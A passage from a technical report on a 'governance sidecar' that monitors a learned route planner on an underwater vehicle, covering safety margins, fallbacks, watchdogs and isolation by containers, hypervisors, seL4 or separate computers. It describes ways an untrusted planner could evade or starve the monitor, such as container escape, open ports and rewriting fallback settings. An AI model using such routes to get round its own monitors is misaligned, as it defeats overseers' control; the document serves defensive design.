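A route can be unsafe even if it breaks no rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it is in what the paper calls the constraint set, the states that satisfy every constraint at that moment. But it cannot stop in time, so it is outside the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep the system within the constraints from then on.

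The sidecar should therefore admit a command only if the following holds:

**x(t) ∈ C and x(t) ∈ S, for every t from 0 to T**

Here x(t) is the vehicle's predicted state after t seconds, including its position, speed and battery charge. C is the constraint set, S is the safe set, T is the horizon, which is how far ahead the sidecar predicts, and ∈ means "is in". The two conditions require that the predicted path breaks no rule and that, at every point along it, the fallback can still keep the vehicle from breaking one.

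Every safe state is also in the constraint set, so meeting the second condition guarantees meeting the first. Checking them separately is still useful because a quick comparison with the chart rejects obviously forbidden routes before the sidecar does the harder calculation, and gives a clear reason for the refusal.

On a long voyage, including the battery in the state can change whether the sidecar allows a route. A route may stay well away from every restricted area but use so much energy that the vehicle could no longer retreat or surface under control. The sidecar should refuse such a route.

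How far ahead the sidecar needs to check depends on the command. For a six-hour route, it can check the whole path against the chart before departure, but it cannot predict the current in hour five, so it has to repeat the test while the vehicle is moving. The repeated test can cover a much shorter period, but that period must be at least the time until the next check, plus the delay before the fallback starts, plus the time the fallback needs to stop the vehicle. If the test fails, the sidecar withdraws its approval of the route.

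The sidecar can determine whether a state is in S in two main ways. It can look the state up in a set that engineers calculated ashore and stored, or it can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that the simulated vehicle stays within the constraints. Hobbs and colleagues describe simulation as useful when the safe set is hard to define but engineers already have a backup manoeuvre. Both methods depend on a model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs from it significantly. A UUV with a damaged thruster, for example, may take much longer to stop than the model predicts.

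### An illustrative safety margin

In this illustrative example, a UUV is heading directly towards a restricted area at 2 m/s. The vehicle starts to brake two seconds after the sidecar detects the problem, and can then slow down by 0.05 m/s every second. A current of 0.25 m/s is pushing it towards the boundary. Its position error grows by 0.5% of the distance travelled since its last satellite fix.

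| Part of the margin | Calculation | After 20 km | After 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel before braking starts | 2 m/s × 2 s | 4 m | 4 m |
| Braking distance | (2 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 0.05 m/s²) | 40 m | 40 m |
| Drift during delay and braking | 0.25 m/s × 42 s | 10.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Position error | 0.5% of distance travelled | 100 m | 500 m |
| **Total** | | **154.5 m** | **554.5 m** |

The sidecar has to act while the vehicle still appears to be 154.5 metres from the forbidden area. The vehicle travels 54.5 metres before it stops, and after 20 km its estimated position can be off by 100 metres. If the sidecar checked only the present position and acted when the estimate reached the boundary, the vehicle would stop 54.5 metres inside the area even with perfect navigation, and could stop 154.5 metres inside with the position error.

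ASTM distinguishes the limit the vehicle must not cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The 2017 edition divides the delay into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor and switch to act, and the time before the recovery function begins its manoeuvre. Designers add the duration of the manoeuvre and can include a safety buffer. The two seconds in the example cover everything before braking starts.

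Position error makes up most of the margin, so the result depends heavily on the assumed drift rate of 0.5%. At 0.1%, the vehicle would need a margin of 154.5 metres after 100 km, the same as in the table after 20 km. At 1%, it would need 1,054.5 metres. A vehicle that measures its speed over the seabed with sonar and has a good inertial sensor, which tracks acceleration and rotation, drifts far less than one that relies on a compass and propeller speed. A programme should take the rate from sea trials of its own vehicle, including trials in water too deep for the sonar to reach the bottom.

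The margin needed also depends on whether 0.5% is a typical error or an upper limit. If it is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, then after 20 km the vehicle will be more than 100 metres closer to the boundary than estimated about one time in six. Allowing for three standard deviations reduces the chance of exceeding the allowance to about one in 740, but raises the margin from 154.5 to 354.5 metres.

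A fixed distance such as the 500 metres in the restricted-area rule is therefore too large early in the voyage and too small later. With these figures, it is enough for the first 89 km after a fix. The rule on degraded sensors helps by making the vehicle surface for a new fix once the error stays above 200 metres, which happens after about 40 km. But if the navigation system underestimates its own error, the vehicle does not surface or widen its margin.

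ASTM permits thresholds that change during operation, so the sidecar could recalculate the margin as the error grows. The vehicle would then lose access to some routes as the voyage continued. For example, a channel one kilometre wide between two restricted areas would be open after 20 km, when the two margins total 309 metres, but closed after 100 km, when they total 1,109 metres. The planner would need the current margin as an input, or it would keep proposing a channel that the vehicle had used on the way out.

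### Warnings, switches and filters

The simplest monitor only warns. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. Warnings sounded in the cockpit and his instructor shouted over the radio, but the aircraft kept diving until its automatic ground collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up. A warning from the sidecar could prompt the planner to find another route, but could not stop it from keeping to the original one.

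A switch hands control to the fallback. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) defines the Simplex version in two lines, which in words are:

- If the predicted next state is in the safe set, send the planner's command unchanged.
- Otherwise, send the fallback's command.

This version predicts only one time step ahead. That is enough if the safe set is correct, because the fallback can recover from any state in it. The design is easy to test, but it gives the planner either full control or none.

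A filter alters the command just enough to make it acceptable. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h(x) that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. For the restricted area, h could be the distance to the boundary minus the required margin. The filter chooses the command closest to the planner's that satisfies this inequality:

**dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)**

The left side is the rate at which h changes, which is negative while the vehicle approaches the limit. Engineers choose α, which is a positive number. The vehicle can approach quickly when it is far from the limit but must slow down as it gets closer. If the vehicle satisfies the inequality continuously, h can shrink towards zero but never falls below it.

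Suppose α is 0.01 per second. When the vehicle is 300 metres from the limit, it may approach at up to 3 m/s, so the planner's 2 m/s passes unchanged. The filter starts to slow the vehicle at 200 metres, and at 100 metres the maximum is 1 m/s. The sharpest braking this requires is 0.02 m/s², which the vehicle can manage. If engineers chose 0.05 per second instead, the filter would not start slowing the vehicle until it was 40 metres from the limit, and would then require braking at 0.1 m/s², twice what the vehicle can do. The vehicle would cross the limit even though the inequality looked correct in the code.

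The current also counts towards the approach speed. If α is 0.01 and the current is 0.25 m/s, the vehicle must stop moving forwards through the water when it is 25 metres from the limit. If it gets closer, it must push back against the current. A vehicle that steers with fins may be unable to do this, because fins need water flowing past them.

Jäger and colleagues identify other difficulties with filters. The filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and for some vehicles there is no reliable limit on how long the solver takes. If constraints conflict, the problem may have no solution. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated vehicle with limited actuators is still an open problem. They also review blending, in which the system sends a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and gradually increases the fallback's share. The commands can cancel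 each other out. For example, if the planner steers left around a rock and the fallback steers right, the averaged command sends the vehicle straight into the rock.

A switch is the better starting point for the governance sidecar because the planner sends whole routes. A sidecar that moved waypoints to avoid an area would be planning routes itself. It would have to check the altered route against every rule, and its software would approach the size and complexity of the planner it was meant to guard against. Filtering is more suitable for single numbers with a clear limit. For example, the sidecar could reduce a speed of 3 m/s to 2 m/s. It would then have to repeat the admission test, because a slower vehicle spends more time in the current and may arrive after its permission has expired.

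### The fallback

After the sidecar refuses a command, the vehicle is still moving and has no new route. If it is partway along an earlier route that still passes the admission test, it can continue for a while. Otherwise it needs a fallback, and each obvious choice has its own hazards.

| Fallback | Advantage | Main hazards | Unsuitable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The mission can resume quickly | Battery use, drift across a boundary | Strong current, long loss of contact |
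| Retreat along the earlier path | The vehicle has already passed through this water safely | Battery use, navigation error, new traffic | Failed navigation, low battery |
| Surface | Satellite fix and contact with operators | Collision with a ship, detection or capture | Ice, shipping lanes, hostile waters |
| Settle on the seabed | Little drift and low power use | Damage to the vehicle or a cable, difficult recovery | Water too deep for the hull, cables, soft mud |

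A vehicle drifts with the current when its motors stop. In the example, the 0.25 m/s current would carry it across the whole 500-metre margin in about 33 minutes. To hold position, the vehicle has to work against the current continuously, and one that cannot hover has to circle. The sidecar should therefore limit how long the vehicle holds position and check throughout that another fallback is still possible.

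Retreat takes the vehicle back along a path it has recently travelled. The path may no longer be clear. For example, a fishing vessel could have lowered a net across it. The vehicle also needs room to turn and enough charge to return, so the sidecar has to reserve that charge in advance. If navigation has failed, the vehicle may not find the path at all.

Surfacing gives operators a chance to intervene and resets the position error, but the ascent takes time. A vehicle 200 metres deep that rises at 0.5 m/s takes 400 seconds to reach the surface, and the current pushes it about 100 metres in that time. If surfacing is the only available fallback, the margin in the example grows from 154.5 to about 244.5 metres after 20 km. At the surface, the vehicle also drifts with wind and waves, and ships may not see it. Surfacing could also reveal a military vehicle's mission or allow an adversary to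 capture it.

A vehicle on the seabed uses little power and hardly drifts, so it can wait a long time, but it cannot easily call for help. Mud may bury its sensors or hold it down, and a trawl net may catch it. Settling near undersea infrastructure could cause the damage that the restricted area exists to prevent. Before the vehicle settled, the sidecar would need to confirm that the water was shallow enough for the hull and that the vehicle was well clear of any charted cable.

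None of the four fallbacks works everywhere, so engineers have to plan them for each part of the voyage. Nagarajan and colleagues require two things at every operating point: a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, designers must develop it or forbid operation there. On a UUV, this would mean marking the chart with the fallbacks available in each area. A vehicle could settle on the bottom in shallow coastal water or surface in the open ocean. Under ice over deep water it could do neither, so the sidecar should refuse any route that would take the vehicle too far in to retreat.

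Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a German Aerospace Center study of a cargo drone whose fallback for crossing a virtual boundary is to end the flight. This is meant to keep the drone from flying over a populated area, and it is acceptable because the drone's routes are over unpopulated land. A UUV's owner may similarly choose to lose the vehicle rather than let it enter a prohibited area.

A programme could arrange the fallbacks in stages. If the sidecar refuses a route, the vehicle might hold position for ten minutes while the planner looks for another, then retreat, and surface if the retreat fails. If navigation fails, it might surface immediately. The 2017 ASTM standard advises designers with several recovery functions to consider the aircraft's state, the likely outcomes and the time each recovery takes. Jäger and colleagues switch between several verified controllers on a mobile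 robot, so the system can choose one that suits the situation. This lets the unverified controller operate over a wider range, but designers must verify each additional fallback and each switch between fallbacks.

### Repeated refusals and rapid switching

After a refusal, the planner may send the same route again, or one that differs by a few metres. Each attempt may be harmless because the sidecar refuses it, but the vehicle uses battery while it waits and the survey makes no progress. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, found that a shield for simulated robots could remove nearly all violations in most tasks by discarding whole actions, but that the robots then completed none of their tasks. Counting only prevented violations would have overstated how well that shield worked.

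The sidecar therefore needs a limit on refusals. It might allow five attempts in ten minutes and then start a fallback that the planner cannot cancel. The 2017 ASTM standard treats repeated use of a recovery function during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. Repeated use could also mean a threshold is too strict, so engineers should examine both after the voyage. Attaching a reason to each refusal, such as the rule's name and the required margin, would help the planner propose an alternative, but it would also help a planner that adapts to refusals find routes just inside the rule's limit.

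Control can also switch back and forth rapidly near a threshold, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the fallback takes over at 154.5 metres and returns control as soon as the estimated distance is greater. If the estimate fluctuates by five metres, control could switch every few seconds. Jäger and colleagues note that chattering degrades performance and wears out actuators. Switching can also make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

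Engineers can prevent this by using two thresholds. The fallback might take over at 154.5 metres and keep control until the vehicle is 250 metres away. They can also set a minimum dwell time, which is how long a controller must stay in charge before the next switch. The minimum should delay only the return to the planner. If it also delayed the fallback, the vehicle could cross the boundary before the fallback took over.

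The 2017 ASTM standard distinguishes temporary recovery, after which the complex function regains control, from terminal recovery, which lasts until the flight ends. For a UUV, a refused route could trigger temporary recovery, and a serious navigation fault could trigger terminal recovery. Before returning control, the sidecar should repeat the full admission test on a new route, because the old one may have become unsafe while the vehicle held position or retreated.

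### If the sidecar stops

If the sidecar crashes, a control system that fails open continues to accept the planner's commands, while one that fails closed accepts no command without a recent approval from the sidecar. Only failing closed is consistent with the governance sidecar's purpose, but it requires a fallback that works without the sidecar.

The control system could store that fallback and start it when a timer runs out. Each approval from the sidecar would reset the timer. With a two-second limit, the vehicle may travel for up to two seconds before the control system detects that the sidecar has failed. In the example, this adds four metres of travel and half a metre of drift to the margin. The timer has to run outside the sidecar, preferably on separate hardware, because a frozen program cannot report its own failure.

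A sidecar can also keep running but stop working properly. For example, if the rule checker freezes while another part of the program keeps sending the regular signal, the timer never runs out. A better test is to send the sidecar a sample route that crosses a restricted area and accept the signal only if it refuses the route. This would also catch some corrupted rules, but not chart errors in places the sample route doesn't cross.

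The sidecar should also count an unfinished check as a refusal, and Sha's sorting example has a timer for this reason. Jäger and colleagues measured their decision module on a robot, where it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case. The worst case is almost 150 times the average, so engineers have to design for the worst case. However, a UUV moving at 2 m/s travels less than a centimetre in 4.13 milliseconds. Sensor delays and slow actuators would matter much more, unless the check involved a far more complicated calculation.

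Sha requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that manages the architecture. The simple controller must also run on time and keep working despite every fault the design allows for. One of his suggestions is to put the controller on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with configurable circuits, where an operating system fault cannot affect it. A UUV could use such a chip for the timer and the stored fallback, even if the planner and the sidecar shared a computer.

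Hook and Skoog add a second switch for when the system's integrity degrades, so that the safety monitors can still work in an emergency. On the UUV, such a switch could move control to a simpler fallback that needs fewer sensors. If power fails completely, no software fallback will run, but a mechanical one still can. For example, an electromagnet can hold a heavy weight and release it when the power fails, so that the vehicle floats to the surface. The vehicle then faces all the hazards of surfacing, with no control over where it comes up.

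After a restart, the sidecar has to reload the rules, confirm that it has the right edition of the chart, and obtain a current position before it approves any command from the planner. The vehicle should stay in the fallback until then. If the sidecar crashes again on the same route, another restart is unlikely to help, so the control system should make the fallback terminal.

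## Is a container separate enough from the software it polices?

The admission test, the timer and the stored fallback work only if the planner cannot interfere with them. Fasano and Silva want the sidecar to be independent of the planner "both logically and organizationally", though not necessarily on a separate computer. Separate contracts help only with organisational independence. Logical independence depends on what the computer prevents the planner from doing, which the thesis does not examine.

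### What containers separate and what they share

A container runs on its host computer as an ordinary program with restrictions. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes how Linux imposes them. Namespaces give each container its own view of the system, so the planner would see its own files, processes and network connections but not the sidecar's. Control groups limit how much processor time and memory a container can use. Engineers can add security modules that restrict which files it may open and which kernel functions it may call.

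The shared kernel enforces all of these restrictions, and if it crashed, both the planner and the sidecar would stop. Flaws in container software have also allowed programs to escape their containers. On the vehicle, an escaped program might be able to change the sidecar's rules or send its own commands to the control system.

Containers share hardware too. The processor's cores usually share a path to main memory and a cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. Many robots also run their neural networks on a graphics processor. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), a software package for drones, requires a toolkit that gives containers access to the host's graphics processor. A learned planner would probably need the same access. The sidecar mostly compares distances and simulates a simple model of the vehicle, so it can run on the main processor without ever waiting for the planner's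 neural network.

The messaging system is another shared resource. In ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, programs publish messages to named topics and subscribe to the topics they need. Unless engineers turn on access controls, any program on the network can publish to any topic, including those that carry commands to the control system.

Drone developers often use containers for convenience. *MIRA* (2026) describes a small indoor research drone that runs ROS 2 in containers so that other laboratories can easily reproduce the software. For that purpose, a container only needs to keep incompatible software libraries apart, which it can do while still letting the program inside it command the motors.

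### What the sidecar needs

A governance sidecar has to meet three requirements:

- The planner cannot alter the sidecar's code, rules, chart or working data.
- The planner cannot use so much of the computer that the sidecar misses its deadlines.
- The planner cannot reach the actuators around the sidecar (the no-bypass condition).

The requirements for separation would be easier to meet if the planner could do no harm beyond choosing bad routes. A neural network produces numbers and cannot rewrite a file by itself, but its container also holds libraries, device drivers and supporting programs. Any of these could contain a bug or malicious code, and engineers may replace some of them when they install a retrained planner. A cautious programme would therefore assume that the planner's container might run any program.

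Engineers can protect the sidecar from alteration by storing its rules where the planner's container can't access them and making them read-only during the voyage. They also have to protect the software that starts and stops containers, because a program that controls that software could replace the sidecar with one that approves everything.

If both containers can write to the memory that holds the route, the planner could change a waypoint after the check, and the vehicle would follow a route that the sidecar never approved. To prevent this, the sidecar should make a private copy of the route, check that copy and send it to the control system.

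### The ContainerDrone experiments

Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois, including Lui Sha, tested the second requirement on a real quadcopter. Their framework, ContainerDrone, combines Sha's Simplex architecture with a container. The complex controller runs in the container, while the simple safety controller and the monitor run directly on the host. Fasano and Silva's design puts the monitor in a second container, but in both designs the trusted and untrusted software share a kernel.

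In the threat model, an attacker hides malicious code in the complex controller, for example through an update, and tries to crash the drone by using up the computer's resources. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not leave the container. They trusted the container software, the hardware and everything on the host, and excluded ordinary bugs and broken parts. The experiments therefore do not show whether a container can protect the sidecar from alteration.

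The drone carried a board of sensors and a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer with four 1.2 GHz cores and one gigabyte of memory. Chen and colleagues gave the container one core to itself and no direct access to any device. Programs on the host sent it copies of the sensor readings over an internal network, and the container returned motor commands 400 times a second. The monitor switched to the safety controller if the commands stopped arriving or if the drone's orientation was too far from its target.

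In the first attack, a program in the container continuously read or wrote a large array in memory. The drone drifted and soon crashed, even though the program could use only one of the four cores. Linux can limit how much memory a container occupies, but not how often the container accesses it. Chen and colleagues then added MemGuard, a kernel module that counts each core's memory accesses and throttles any core that exceeds its budget. Under the same attack, the drone wobbled briefly and then steadied.

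In another test, the attacker flooded the host with network packets. The drone flew in widening circles until the monitor detected the orientation error, stopped accepting input from the container and switched controllers. When the attacker shut down the complex controller in flight, the monitor detected that the commands had stopped and made the same switch. Chen and colleagues show one flight for each case, so the results show that the defences can work but not how often.

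The crash result does not apply directly to a UUV, because a quadcopter has to correct its balance many times a second, whereas a sidecar that checks routes can be a second late without much harm. If the control system fails closed, a starved sidecar causes false refusals rather than false admissions. A faulty planner could then end the mission early, but it could not take the vehicle into the restricted area by slowing the sidecar down. This is another reason to keep the timer and the fallback on separate hardware.

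Chen and colleagues also compared a container with a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel. On average, the four cores were idle 98% of the time with a container and 82% with a virtual machine. This comparison overstates how much processing time virtual machines need, because the one in the test emulated an older processor. Virtual machines run much faster on modern processors, which have built-in support for them.

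Chen and colleagues recommended a formally verified operating system for the host but used Linux because they knew of no autopilot hardware that worked with a verified one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) still uses a container framework against denial-of-service attacks as its example of container isolation for drones. Some later designs add protection below the container. For example, the design in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) monitors the commands that reach a drone's flight controller and uses a verified kernel, seL4, to isolate the software. It is meant to withstand an attacker who has compromised both the ground station and part of the drone's own software.

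### The time cost of containers

Moving software into containers need not slow it down. Betz, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software*, divided Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars, into eight containers. Planning, control and the interface to the vehicle each had their own. The test car drove a simulated route through Tokyo without other traffic, and Betz and colleagues collected 100 valid runs for each arrangement. They measured the time from a sensor reading to the resulting control command, in milliseconds:

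| Computer and measure | No containers | One container | Eight containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86, mean | 195 | 185 | 179 |
| x86, longest | 1,438 | 554 | 903 |
| Arm, mean | 259 | 257 | 244 |
| Arm, longest | 1,389 | 607 | 1,169 |

Autoware was faster on average in eight containers than in none. Betz and colleagues suspect that the containers kept other Linux processes from interfering with it, but they could not confirm the cause, so other software may not benefit. For a sidecar, the longest delays matter more than the average, and these were much longer with eight containers than with one. Betz and colleagues warn designers of real-time systems about this trade-off.

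The longest delay with eight containers, 1,169 milliseconds, would have little effect on a UUV. At 2 m/s, the vehicle travels 2.3 metres in that time, and the total safety margin in the earlier example is 154.5 metres. The delay also covers a chain of 17 processing steps, while the sidecar adds only a message and a check. A route of 100 waypoints, each with four eight-byte values, takes up 3.2 kilobytes and so fits in a four-kilobyte message. Betz and colleagues sent messages of that size from one container to another and back in an average of 10 microseconds on the x86 computer and 33 on the Arm one.

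The experiment did not test safety separation. Its containers had no limits on processor time, and all of them communicated over the host's network. A governance sidecar would need those limits and a more restricted network, which could change the timing. A UUV would probably also have a smaller computer than the 16-core and 32-core machines in the experiment.

### Closing the routes around the sidecar

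Many drones already have a physical boundary that could help enforce the no-bypass condition. *Veloxity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a companion computer plans the flight and a separate flight control unit reads the sensors and commands the actuators. In the paper's system, a serial cable connects the two. On a UUV built this way, engineers could give the sidecar's container, but not the planner's, access to the serial port. The planner would receive copies of the sensor data, as in ContainerDrone.

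As a second barrier, the control system could accept only commands that carry the sidecar's digital signature. The sidecar would sign each approved route with a secret key that the planner cannot read, and add a sequence number and an expiry time so that nobody could reuse an old approval. A checksum can reveal accidental damage to a message, but it cannot replace the signature because any program can calculate a valid checksum for a forged command. If the key is stored on a computer where the sidecar and the planner share a kernel, a program that gained control of the kernel could read the key and also use the serial port.

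Engineers then have to look for less obvious routes to the actuators. For example, a planner that can change the control system's settings might overwrite the stored retreat position, and the vehicle would go to the new position the next time the fallback ran. They also need to check maintenance ports, software updates and payload equipment that can release weights. The planner should also be unable to write to the navigation data that the sidecar uses, although sensors they share raise other problems.

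Checking the settings alone can miss an open route. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a system that lets language models command drones. Its developers set up the host's firewall and assumed it was closed, and they discovered only by probing from outside that some container ports remained open. A test of the no-bypass condition should also probe for open routes, starting in the planner's container. A test program would try every network address, device and message topic it could find. The vehicle would pass only if none of these attempts moved an actuator. Engineers should repeat the test whenever they change the planner's container, because a new version may have different network settings.

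The language-model system also applies its safety check at the point where each command becomes available, so no command can skip it. If the check fails to run properly, the system blocks the command and records the failure separately from an approval. A sidecar could do both. But a test can only find the routes around the check that someone thought to try. Stronger assurance requires a description of every permitted connection and evidence that no others exist.

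### Hypervisors

A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer into several virtual machines. If the sidecar ran in its own virtual machine, a crash of the planner's Linux kernel would not stop the sidecar. The type best suited to a vehicle is a static partitioning hypervisor, which assigns processor cores, memory and devices to each virtual machine at startup and does not change those assignments afterwards. Engineers could assign the control system link to the sidecar's virtual machine alone.

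Martins and Pinto (2023), in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, compared four open-source hypervisors on a four-core board. The overhead could be below 1% without interference from another virtual machine, but interference raised it to as much as 60%, even after they had reserved part of the shared cache for each virtual machine. Reserving the cache could slow programs by up to 20%. Interference could also increase the delay in responding to a device's signal by several orders of magnitude.

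A hypervisor removes the shared kernel, but its virtual machines still compete for memory, as the containers did when the ContainerDrone quadcopter crashed. Martins and Pinto recommend limiting each virtual machine's memory traffic, as MemGuard does for each core. Engineers should measure the sidecar's longest check while a test program in the planner's virtual machine generates as much memory traffic as it can. If a check normally takes 100 milliseconds, a 60% overhead would raise it to 160 milliseconds.

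Partitioning can still help a lot with ordinary workloads. In *Jiao*, Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the control cycle of an industrial robot arm, which repeats 1,000 times a second. When the arm's control software shared the computer with other programs, 2% of the cycles were more than 50 microseconds early or late. With partitioning, none were, and the largest error fell from 321.5 to 32.8 microseconds. A UUV's route check does not need such precise timing, but the vehicle's control system might need partitioning if it shared a computer with the planner.

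Yen and colleagues also designed a "Safe IO Cell", a separate partition that directly controls the circuits that enable the motors and apply the brakes, so it can stop the arm whatever the other partitions do. A UUV would need a different safe action, because it drifts when its motors stop. The cell also waits for an operator's confirmation before it lets the arm resume, which a submerged vehicle cannot obtain. Yen and colleagues measured only the timing, and left systematic tests with injected faults to future work.

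*Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026) argues that partitioning reproduces the limits of two separate processors in software, so autonomy and control cannot easily share resources. This is a disadvantage for a drone that needs all its computing power for vision, but mostly an advantage for the sidecar. However, the planner cannot use a core reserved for the sidecar, even when the sidecar is idle.

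Aircraft and car makers already use hypervisors in this role. *Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2021) describes XtratuM, an avionics hypervisor of about 9,000 lines of code that runs its virtual machines on a fixed schedule. Linux has tens of millions of lines, so assessors have far less code to examine if a safety case relies on XtratuM instead. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) describes VOSYSmonitor, which complies with the second-highest level of the car industry's functional safety standard and can run a safety-critical operating system beside a general-purpose one.

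### seL4 and DARPA's CASE programme

The seL4 kernel has stronger evidence behind it. It is a microkernel, so it performs only the most basic functions and leaves the rest to separate programs. Its developers have proved mathematically that the code follows its specification and keeps programs apart, except where the system's designer has connected them. Engineers can also use it as a hypervisor.

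*Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that used seL4 to put monitors around an existing drone planner. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for the work through its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) programme. The team started with a surveillance drone whose mission computer ran a radio, a planner, a program that divided the flight plan into waypoints, and a connection to the flight control computer. Their analysis identified the planner and the ground station as the main sources of cyberattack.

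The team moved the planner and its Linux system, unchanged, into a virtual machine on seL4. Outside the virtual machine, a filter passed only correctly formed flight plans. A geofence monitor raised an alert if a plan entered a forbidden zone or left a permitted one, and another monitor checked that the planner was still responding. The project's design tools let engineers pair a monitor with a switch that blocks messages after an alert. This design is close to the governance sidecar. The team reports that the system resisted a variety of attacks, but gives no error rates.

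CASE also offers a way to prove the no-bypass condition. Engineers model every software component and permitted connection, and the tools check that no path in the model goes around the filter. The tools then generate the code that connects the components. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes a proof that the generated system contains every connection in the model and no others. If someone later adds a direct connection from the planner to the flight controller, the safety case no longer supports the claim that the filter cannot be bypassed.

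A UUV programme would have to respect two limits of the proofs. They cover only the connections in the model, so they would not cover a cable left out of it. They also apply only to particular processors. The drone's computer ran a fully verified version of seL4, but a later demonstration for a Chinook helicopter used processors that the proofs did not yet cover, although Cofer and colleagues expected only minor differences.

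Timing needs separate work. The drone's programs ran in fixed time slots, so a faulty planner could not take time from the monitors, but the designers still had to determine how long each program could take. In the helicopter project, the early estimates for the more complex monitors were too low. Slots also add waiting time. If the sidecar has a 10-millisecond slot in every 100 milliseconds, a route that arrives just after the slot ends waits 90 milliseconds for the next one. A check that needs 30 milliseconds of computing takes three slots, so the answer comes 300 milliseconds after the route arrives. A UUV at 2 m/s travels 60 centimetres in that time.

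More recent work has moved software out of a container and onto seL4. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports a test of RapidEdge, mission software for groups of drones that Collins Aerospace normally installs in a container. The team ran part of RapidEdge unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, and the drones completed a surveillance mission in simulation. Two of the RapidEdge applications had to run elsewhere because the software needs several processor cores and seL4's support for multiple cores was unfinished. The test supports using seL4 to isolate existing mission software, but not yet to govern it, because a behaviour monitor was still on the list of future additions.

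### A separate computer

A second computer gives the sidecar its own processor, memory and kernel, so the planner can no longer slow it through shared hardware. The board can be light. *RISCuer* (2020), which describes a set of search-and-rescue drones, lists their companion computer, an ODROID-XU4, at about 70 grams. The same model ran the planner and monitors in the CASE drone. Yen and colleagues point out that separate computers add wiring, cost and parts that can fail. On a UUV, the extra board also needs space in a watertight housing.

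Power may matter more than weight on a long voyage. A computer that draws, say, five watts uses 3.6 kilowatt-hours in 30 days. A microcontroller that draws half a watt uses a tenth of that, but might not have enough memory for the charts or be fast enough to make the predictions.

The link between the computers adds a delay. At 115,200 bits per second, a common speed for serial links, the 3.2-kilobyte route takes about 0.28 seconds to send, and the UUV travels 56 centimetres in that time. The planner could also flood the link with messages, as the attacker did in the ContainerDrone experiment, so the sidecar needs to limit how many it accepts.

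A separate computer may still share the vehicle's battery, sensors and cooling, and it does not enforce the no-bypass condition by itself. If both computers connect to the same network as the control system, and the control system accepts commands from either, the planner can bypass the sidecar by sending commands directly to the control system.

### Comparing the options

The examples in the table are the illustrative ones from the text, and each option can have further costs on a particular vehicle.

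| Option | What it isolates | What the planner and sidecar still share | Added weight | Added power | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Files, process views, network views, quotas of processor time and memory | Kernel, cache, memory bandwidth, power supply, often the graphics processor and message bus | None | Very little | Microseconds per message in tests, but no guaranteed maximum |
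| Partitioning hypervisor | Kernels, cores, memory areas, devices | Hypervisor, cache, memory bandwidth, power supply | None | A reserved core | Under 1% without interference, up to 60% with it |
| seL4 with fixed time slots | Kernels, memory areas, time slots, all connections except those in the design | seL4, processor, cache, power supply | None | Reserved processor time | Wait for the next slot, 90 ms in the example |
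| Separate computer | Kernel, processor, memory | Sensors, communication link, usually the power supply | About 70 g for a small board, plus wiring and housing | 5 W in the example | 0.28 s to send a route in the example |

Fasano and Silva are right that the sidecar does not need its own computer, since seL4 can provide strong separation on a shared one. But organisational separation alone is not enough, so the programme also has to specify and test the technical separation.

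Containers may provide enough separation for an unarmed survey vehicle in open water if the planner's software comes from a trusted source and the control system fails closed. The owner would have to explicitly accept the remaining risk that a kernel flaw or malicious code could defeat the sidecar. If a forbidden command could kill someone or damage a major cable, the sidecar should have its own virtual machine or computer.

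Engineers can also divide the work between the control board and the sidecar. The control board could keep the timer, the stored fallback and a few simple limits, such as a maximum depth and an outer boundary for the mission. The sidecar could run in a virtual machine on the planner's computer, which has enough memory for the full chart and the route predictions. If the planner defeated the sidecar, the planner could send the vehicle across the cable area, but the control board would still stop the vehicle from going below the maximum depth or beyond the outer boundary.

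## Which rules can the sidecar enforce, and which lie beyond it?

Even a sidecar that the planner can neither alter nor bypass cannot enforce every rule. Computer scientists have studied the limits of monitors for more than 25 years, mostly for software that protects data. Much of their theory also applies to a vehicle. However, unlike a program, a UUV keeps moving after a monitor tries to halt it, and its sensors give the sidecar only rough information about its position and surroundings.

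### "Never" and "eventually"

In enforcement theory, a run is the full sequence of commands and events in a voyage. Under most rules, each run is either allowed or forbidden.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, as in "the vehicle never enters the cable area". A vehicle that breaks this rule does so at a definite moment, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the vehicle eventually reports its position". A vehicle that has been silent for a month has not yet broken this rule, because it might still report tomorrow.

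If P is the set of allowed runs and στ means the run σ followed by the run τ, the definitions are:

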